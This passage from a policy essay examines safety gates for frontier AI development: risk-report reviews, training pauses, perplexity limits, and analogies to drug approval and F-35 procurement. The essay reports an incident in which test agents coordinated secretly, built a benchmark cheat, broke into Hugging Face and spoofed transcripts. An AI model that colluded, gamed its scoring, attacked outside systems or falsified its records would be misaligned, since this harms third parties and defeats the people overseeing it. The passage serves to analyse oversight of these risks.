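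The reports have been less reliable on the speed of AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version. The public and private versions of the August report differed on the same subject. According to the public version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

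METR had access to the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. At that rate, two years of progress take a year and about six days. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own later estimate ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

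The difference between "not yet 2" and "about 2" affected Anthropic's obligations, because crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted report. Anthropic invited METR to do a review anyway and gave it extensive private data. But the company had complained that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare thresholds crossed. Version 3 greatly reduced the consequences of such a declaration, though Anthropic is still the one that makes it.

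The correction also came slowly, 12 weeks after the report, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, reported that this model had not met it. The statements are compatible because the threshold also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and the company based its decision on future models.

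Anthropic's roadmap had described this level of automation as plausible "as soon as early 2027", and the company expected to finish most of its goals by then. When it declared the threshold met, its latest published roadmap still set a target of January 1, 2027 for the central records of AI development, one of the measures its policy lists for that threshold. By Anthropic's own judgment, it had reached the threshold before the planned safeguards were in place. A gate would have required a halt at that point, but version 3 of the policy did not require one.

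Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the problem worse. But the public has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence matters a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a smaller review of the August report's section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it did not use the veto or redact anything.

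### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Anthropic's roadmap reserves no resources, and an earlier promise by OpenAI shows why a reservation is hard to enforce. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to give the team, over the next four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

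The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

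The pledge was worded so that OpenAI could fall short of it without clearly breaking it. According to Fortune's sources, nobody had told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the end. The pledge also covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI published no figures on what the team used, so the public learned of the shortfall only after people had left.

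### What would make a parallel track binding

A company could make a later step conditional on meeting its most important goals. Anthropic, for example, could promise not to let more capable models do research on a large scale until it has the central records that would help it notice sabotage. This would turn one part of the track into a gate, but only for work the company already knows how to do.

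Making every goal a condition of release would be a mistake. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could outdo its bug bounty program, and it would probably not have published that goal if missing it would have blocked a release. Research goals work better as public targets, because a company that risks a penalty for missing its goals will choose easy ones.

A company can promise resources more easily than discoveries. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a promise should specify a share of current computing power for each quarter, and that the company should publish how much the safety teams used.

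Someone other than management should also control changes to the goals. Anthropic's board has to approve a new version of the policy, but the policy names nobody who must approve a change to the roadmap. Staff would find it harder to drop a goal quietly if the trust had to agree before a deadline moved and missed goals stayed listed as missed.

Outside reviewers could decide whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold, and finish before the next major release instead of twelve weeks after the report. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company who have access similar to an employee's, which should make faster reviews possible. For compulsory reviews, its policy already lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic could offer the same terms for voluntary reviews and give up any right of veto. It would lose little by doing so, since it has not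 used the veto on any review so far.

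## Gates on training and internal use

By the time a release gate applies to a dangerous model, its developer has already taken several risks. It has kept the weights on its computers, where thieves might reach them, and tested the model on the tasks most likely to go wrong. Its staff may also have spent months using the model to build the next one. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began experimenting with gates on these earlier steps, partly because of an accident during a test.

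### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages.

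METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the benchmark, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

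No rule about release could have prevented this, because no customer was using the agents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does include an earlier gate. It requires safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had been using since February. If these agents ran on such a model, either OpenAI did not count a test as internal use or its safeguards were too weak. A new rule should specify whether tests count as internal use. If they don't, a developer can run a thousand agents on hacking problems with weaker safeguards than it would require if the same agents were fixing its software.

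A developer needs tests to find out whether a model is safe, so it can't wait until it knows the model is safe before testing it. But it can finish building a secure test environment first. OpenAI moved in this direction in August, when it tightened isolation and paused some of its training for two weeks.

The investigation also cast doubt on the evidence such gates rely on. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A developer that uses agents' records to decide whether a model is ready for wider use could therefore approve it on false evidence.

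Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thought the whole industry should treat the break-in as its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that models will become more capable without becoming better behaved, and the evidence on OpenAI's next model, Astra, is mixed.

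### Theft and self-improvement

Strong security before training makes it harder to steal the finished weights. But Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves can also steal a company's improved methods for building models, which they could use to build a dangerous model even if the company never did. A gate on training protects against this only if its security conditions also cover research.

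A release gate does not protect against self-improvement either. Suppose a company withholds a model from customers for three months while its own researchers use it every day. If the model speeds up their work, the company may have a more capable model by the end of the delay, before outsiders have seen either one.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is double the usual rate. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

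Once the threshold was met, Anthropic had to finish several roadmap goals and get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. Two promises to delay a model, both dependent on what competitors do, also took effect. The policy did not require Anthropic to stop training or to stop using its models for research.

That is a serious gap, because a threshold based on expected progress can give a warning before the dangerous model exists, when a gate on training can still be fully effective. Twenty days later, Anthropic's leaders announced a gate of this kind anyway.

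### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights first. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

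Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). If they stay only for the six weeks, they will do about 12 person-years of safety work and that much less work on making models more capable. Losing that work may slow Anthropic more than the late start does.

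*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This makes the delay a gate, because training has to wait for a condition, not just a date. But Amodei's explanation mentions only "a higher standard of alignment and security", so if training goes ahead in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met that standard.

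Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei called the wait an experiment and suggested 60 to 90 days in his proposals for legislation.

The amount of work lost to a wait depends on how much better the new model is. If it would let researchers work 10 percent faster than the old one, a 14-day wait loses them about 1.4 days of work at the old pace. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days of work. Researchers therefore lose little when models improve slowly and much more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. Amodei aptly compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

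Two weeks also gives testers time to test a model before it starts work on its successor. Apollo Research judged its results on Astra inconclusive, partly because it had only three days to test the model. But some problems appear only when many agents work together for a long time, and two weeks may not be enough to find them.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, so the waits would total 84 days.

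### How much time the delays buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explained that in the group's model of AI progress, the pretraining run is delayed but research and development continue. This is probably why the effect is so small. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, so the run that begins in January will use better methods than one begun in November would have. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed.

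The group also modeled waiting periods before new AI systems can help with AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's latest model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
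| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
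| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A short wait that Anthropic repeats with every model thus gains more time than a single longer delay to training. But even repeated waits have a modest effect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that none of these measures gains nearly that much time.

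The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so they only weakly confirm each other. Lifland also described the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait as highly uncertain, and they generously assume that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so it may gain less time than the table shows.

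The estimates measure how long a gate delays dangerous abilities, which is only part of a gate's purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the new weights, the pause is worthwhile even if it slows progress by only two days.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would put a gate on training at a particular number. A language model gives a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the *i*-th token that actually appeared, then over *N* tokens

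log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which researchers also call "loss". A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and argued that developers should use perplexity for shared safety standards. He expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of roughly 2). He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was replacing today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

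This if-then commitment has an unusually measurable trigger. A developer can calculate perplexity without choosing which dangers to test for, and can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The requirement that follows is less exact, because the industry would still have to agree on what counts as a good enough monitor.

It might not have long to do so. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI about 11 months at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

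Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. He pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, that a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

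OpenAI's models support Kaplan's first point. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress between those two models.

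The worry about reinforcement learning is also reasonable, since a limit that led developers to do more of it could make models behave worse. This training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were intensely focused on how a test scored success.

Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one involving the training data.

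Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their perplexity scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in four. The model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 4. The model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a perplexity of 2, though it predicts the word no better. Developers could fix this by measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts.

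Progress that builds up while the limit is in force would be harder to deal with. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them, and Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed or broken. They also think it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki did not name one.

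Perplexity would work better as one of several triggers than as the only limit. A model that reaches a new low in perplexity has very likely become more capable, so developers would have good reason to demand stronger safeguards. But reinforcement learning may also have made a model more capable while its perplexity stayed above the limit.

### Checking the gates from outside

Almost nobody outside a company can see whether a training run has started, whereas customers notice a delayed release because they can't use the model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is some protection, but employees could disagree about when the run would otherwise have begun.

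Better records would make a pause easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much AI research their models do, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The computing figures are the most useful for checking a pause, because a large pretraining run needs computing power that a company would have to account for. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

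The 14-day rule is harder to check than the training delay, because it depends on the purpose of the work. If an agent fixes a bug in software that both safety and capabilities teams use, Anthropic has to decide whether the agent broke the rule. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a simpler rule that would forbid all internal use except safety testing. The developer would file a hash of each version of a model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, and it does not reveal them. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. An auditor could then check that any version in use had a fingerprint on file from at least that long ago. The fingerprint can't show whether someone used the model secretly during the wait, so the auditor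 would also need usage records.

annawang would let the developer continue training during the wait. If each version that a developer submitted for testing also stopped its training, the developer would have a reason to submit fewer versions.

### If rivals continue

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They warned that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

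Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be almost half of it. If the AI Futures estimate is right, though, the delay slows Anthropic's progress toward dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The two views are compatible, since a company can lose six weeks of sales from a new product while its research hardly slows. But critics can't reasonably argue both that the delay is trivial and that it lets a careless rival build dangerous AI first.

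Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want American companies to resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

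Some gates are worth having even if no rival copies them. If Anthropic secures its weights before training, its competitors and their governments can't get ahead by stealing the model. If OpenAI isolates its agents before testing them, companies like Hugging Face will suffer fewer break-ins, whatever Google does. A wait before using a model for capabilities research is less valuable if rivals don't copy it, because much of its value lies in slowing the whole field. If Anthropic waits 14 days and its rivals start using their new models immediately, Anthropic gets more time for testing, but the field advances almost as fast as before.

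## When waiting is worth its cost

A gate delays a release only by the time needed to finish the safety work that remains once the model is otherwise ready. A company can do much of the safety work while the model is still training, such as building filters and writing tests. Final capability tests and attempts to break the model's safeguards need the finished model or something very close to it.

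Suppose a company needs 20 weeks to build a model and 12 weeks for safety work, 4 of which require the finished model.

| Plan | Release | Safety work left at release |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model, then do all the safety work | Week 32 | None |
| Overlap the two, with a gate | Week 24 | None |
| Overlap the two, without a gate | Week 20 | 4 weeks |

A gate therefore delays release by four weeks compared with a parallel track. Treating the gate as a strict sequence overstates that delay by a factor of three. But the company gets the shorter delay only if it starts the other eight weeks of safety work in time. If it put them off until week 18, it could not release the model until week 30, so a gate gives managers a reason to start early.

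### The break-even point

If each week of delay costs $50 million, four weeks cost $200 million. If the harm at stake is $100 billion, waiting pays once it lowers the chance of that harm by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. In general, waiting is worth its cost when

Δ*p* × *H* > *w* × *c*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *w* is the number of weeks and *c* is the cost of each week. Only the risk that the extra weeks remove counts. If a model carries a 5 percent risk that four more weeks of work can't reduce, that may be a reason never to release it, but it is no reason to wait four weeks.

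The figures are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Reduction in risk needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 points |
| The harm is $1 trillion | 0.02 points |
| One time in four, the tests find a fault that takes eight more weeks to repair | 0.3 points |
| Releasing early teaches lessons that lower the risk by 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
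| A rival sells an equally dangerous model, so waiting prevents only a quarter as much harm | 0.8 points |
| The company counts only the $5 billion of harm that it would pay for itself | 4 points |

The last row explains much of the pressure on gates. The company bears most of the losses from a delay, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on strangers, so its managers could do the calculation honestly and still release a model that everyone else would want them to hold back. Lost revenue is also a poor measure of what society loses from a delay. Some customers buy four weeks later or from a competitor, so society loses less than the company does. Other users would have gained far more from the model than they paid, so the lost revenue understates their loss.

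The row about rivals gives the reasoning behind OpenAI's competitor clause. That reasoning applies to misuse, but not to the risk that a company's own model will break into other people's computers unprompted, because a rival's recklessness doesn't reduce that risk.

### Releases that cannot be undone

A company can repair or withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't take back weights it has published. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, four weeks of testing would certainly find the flaw, and each week of using a flawed model brings a 0.2 percent chance of the $100 billion harm.

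If the company hosts the model and tests it after release, a flawed model is in use for four weeks before the repair. Waiting would avoid a risk of about 0.08 percent (10 percent of 0.8 percent), which is below the break-even point, so the company should release the model and test it at the same time. If the company publishes the weights, flawed copies stay in use, and over two years a flawed model has a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁴) of causing the harm. Waiting then avoids a risk of about 1.9 percent, more than nine times the break-even point, so the delay would be justified even if the test caught only one flaw in nine.

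The case for releasing a hosted model early depends on the company finishing the tests on schedule. Anthropic's misuse classifiers had a gap that lasted eleven months. If delayed testing left a flaw unrepaired for that long, waiting would have averted a risk of about 0.9 percent, and a release gate would have been the better choice for a hosted model too. Withdrawing a model can prevent further misuse, but it can't undo what people have already done with it, such as making a pathogen.

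In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher developed the idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, now known as quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of what a decision-maker learns by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

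The example of the published weights shows how this can change a decision. Suppose publishing them would bring the world $3 billion in benefits. The expected harm is about $1.9 billion, so publishing today has an expected value of about $1.1 billion, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favor it. But if the company waits four weeks and publishes only if the model proves sound, the expected value is 90 percent of $3 billion, minus $200 million for the delay, or $2.5 billion, so waiting is better. If the tests could reveal nothing, waiting would only lose $200 million.

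Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed similar reasoning for companies deciding whether to build factories or launch products. They stressed that waiting brings better but never complete information, so a company can't wait for certainty. McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost (*The Value of Waiting to Invest*, 1986). That factor of two doesn't carry over to AI. The threshold might need to be higher, since an AI company puts other people at risk as well as its own money, or lower, since its opportunity may shrink while rivals catch up.

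### What a release can teach

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone went ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". Red-teaming fits the assumption, because the company gets the results whether or not it releases the model. But waiting never produces evidence of how the public misuses a model, which is the sound central point in OpenAI's case for iterative deployment.

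A small trial can provide some of this evidence at lower risk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business that can adopt an AI system now, wait, or pay for a pilot. The business can learn from the pilot before it makes the larger decision, and a developer can learn from a limited release in the same way. According to the paper, deciding in stages has this value only if the possible losses are bounded and the later decision could still go either way.

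Both conditions are hard to meet. A limited release contains the damage from a model that can hack better than the damage from one with dangerous biological knowledge. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra to paying customers within days of its limited release, which left very little time for the first users' findings to change the decision.

### Drugs sold before their final trials

In the United States, a company must normally show that a drug helps patients before selling it. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases if they show early signs, such as shrinking tumors, that are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial while the drug is on sale.

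Accelerated approval gets cancer drugs to patients about three years sooner than ordinary approval, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The study covers all 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61 percent had full approval, 18 percent had lost their approval and 20 percent were still waiting. Of the uses with a final outcome, almost one in four had lost approval, typically after nearly four years on the market.

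The confirmatory trials often run late, though estimates differ. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* found that 54 of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 had missed their deadlines. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 35 of 104 approvals with unfinished trials had at least one trial past its original date, and four had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late. This lower figure is less informative because many of the unfinished trials weren't due yet. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives the most favorable estimate, counting 22 of 30 long-pending approvals as on time, but 12 of those 22 were on time only by revised deadlines.

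A drug can stay on sale after a trial fails to confirm its benefit. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 86 required trials of drugs for diseases other than cancer. Nine trials, covering eight approved uses, failed to confirm a benefit. Only one of these uses lost its approval because of the failure, more than 11 years after the approval was granted. Three others later won full approval after different trials succeeded. But the FDA can act on a failed trial. On September 30, 2026, it withdrew approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

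Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that early sale also added about 76,000 years of life among patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of that gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17 percent took them for uses that later lost approval. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Waiting would have been right for many of these drugs but a serious mistake for a few, and the FDA could not know in advance which drugs those were.

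In December 2022, Congress compromised by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval". Under FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance, the agency would generally withhold approval unless the company has started enrolling patients, set a reasonable completion date and made enough progress to suggest that it will meet that date. Starting early matters because patients have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once their doctors can prescribe the drug. Companies must also report on progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently.

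There is some evidence that this will help. Among drugs that eventually won full approval, Tibau and colleagues found that the median wait after accelerated approval was 2.8 years if the trial was already running by then and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Part of the difference is just the head start those trials had, and companies may also start trials sooner for their most promising drugs.

The comparison with AI is strongest for incentives. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little to gain from finishing the trial quickly and could lose the product if the trial fails. An AI company that postpones safety tests until after release is in the same position. The 2022 law suggests a partial gate that would add little burden. Before release, the company would have to show that monitoring is running, that outside testers have access and that the remaining work has staff and a deadline. This would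 prevent the company from selling a model for months before starting the work, though it would not guarantee good results.

The comparison is also weaker because confirmatory trials mainly test whether a drug works, while AI safety tests check whether a model is dangerous. A closer parallel is Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that its maker run a further safety study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported that the study had enrolled only 21 of 300 planned patients by the fall of 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug, a danger the study was meant to measure.

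Patients who take an unproven drug do so by choice, with a doctor's advice, and may die if they have to wait. The victims of an engineered pandemic would not have chosen the risk, and most AI users can wait four weeks without serious harm. Studies also need to be quick, because OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, and a three-year study would describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

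### Fighters built before their flight tests

The F-35 is a fighter jet that Lockheed Martin makes for the US military and its allies. In 2001, the Pentagon chose to develop, test and manufacture it at the same time, an approach called concurrency. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon had bought 121 jets by 2012, although only 22 percent of the flight testing was complete in time to inform that year's purchase. The Pentagon planned to buy 289 jets, for $57.8 billion, before the testing ended.

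Tests kept finding faults, so the Pentagon had to fix jets it had already bought. According to a GAO audit, the program office projected repairs of about $900 million for the jets in the first four annual contracts, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 American ones. It expected to spend another $827 million repairing jets from the next six contracts. Later Pentagon estimates of the total were similar, at $1.69 billion according to Drew and $1.76 billion a year later according to Inside Defense.

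These repairs would add only about 3 percent to the price of the 289 jets. A buyer who badly needed fighters might well have paid that to get them years earlier if nothing else had gone wrong. But GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) names the overlap as a major cause of the program's wider problems, along with starting before the Pentagon understood the technology. Between 2001 and 2012, the program's expected cost rose from $233 billion to $396 billion for 14 percent fewer jets, and full-rate production slipped by seven years. GAO did not calculate how much of this came from the overlap alone.

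Repairs also competed with new production. In 2017, the head of the F-35 program considered leaving 108 early jets without full combat ability because upgrading them would threaten plans to build more, according to *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?* by the watchdog group POGO. An AI company faces the same choice when the engineers who could repair an old model's safeguards are also needed to build the next model.

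The Pentagon eventually used something like a gate. Defense One (2025) reported that the Pentagon refused new F-35s for a year because an upgrade wasn't ready, then began accepting them in July 2024 with incomplete software. GAO (2026) found that the share of time in which the fleet's jets could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. Air Force officials attributed part of the decline in 2025 to the new jets accepted with incomplete software, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*.

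Forecasts of how long testing will take can also be too optimistic. In 2017, the program office expected development tests to finish five months late, while GAO estimated twelve months based on the program's actual pace. If the four weeks in the AI example slipped in the same proportion, they would become nearly ten, and the break-even point would rise from 0.2 to almost 0.5 points. A company that wants its managers to respect a gate should plan for the longer delay.

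The comparison with AI is least reliable when it comes to repairs. Mechanics have to fix each jet separately, so every jet built before testing ends adds to the repair bill. A company that hosts its model can fix it once for all users, so correcting an early release costs much less. Published weights are harder to fix than a jet, because the Pentagon knows where its aircraft are, while a developer can't track every copy of its weights. Most of the F-35's faults also harm the buyer, through added expense and reduced readiness, so the repair bill accounts for a good part of the damage. If an AI model helped someone attack a hospital or make a weapon, the cost of repairing the model would be a tiny part of the loss.

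## Gates set by governments

Governments can ease the commercial pressure to release a model early by requiring the same safety work of every developer. Their laws and proposals differ mainly in what has to happen before a release. Some require developers to disclose information, such as their safety rules and test results. Some require the developer to assess the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. Others bring in outside testers, and the strictest require the developer to get permission to release the model.

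Under a disclosure law, a developer can release a dangerous model as long as it is honest about the danger. A duty to assess risk is stricter, but developers usually do the assessment themselves. Outside testing gives other people evidence about the model, though they don't always have the power to act on it. A rule that requires permission keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas a power to block lets the model go on sale if an overworked regulator does nothing.

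| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What comes before release | Who judges the model | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published framework and report | Developer | No; it can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published framework and report | Developer | No; it can seek fines |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force | Risk assessment, usually with outside tests | Developer, but the European Commission can disagree | Yes, by restricting or recalling the model |
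| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Controls and audits, not tied to a release | Developer and its auditor | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluation by independent organizations | No binding federal standard | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval | Regulator | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests against government standards | Government | Yes |

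### Laws that hold a company to its own rules

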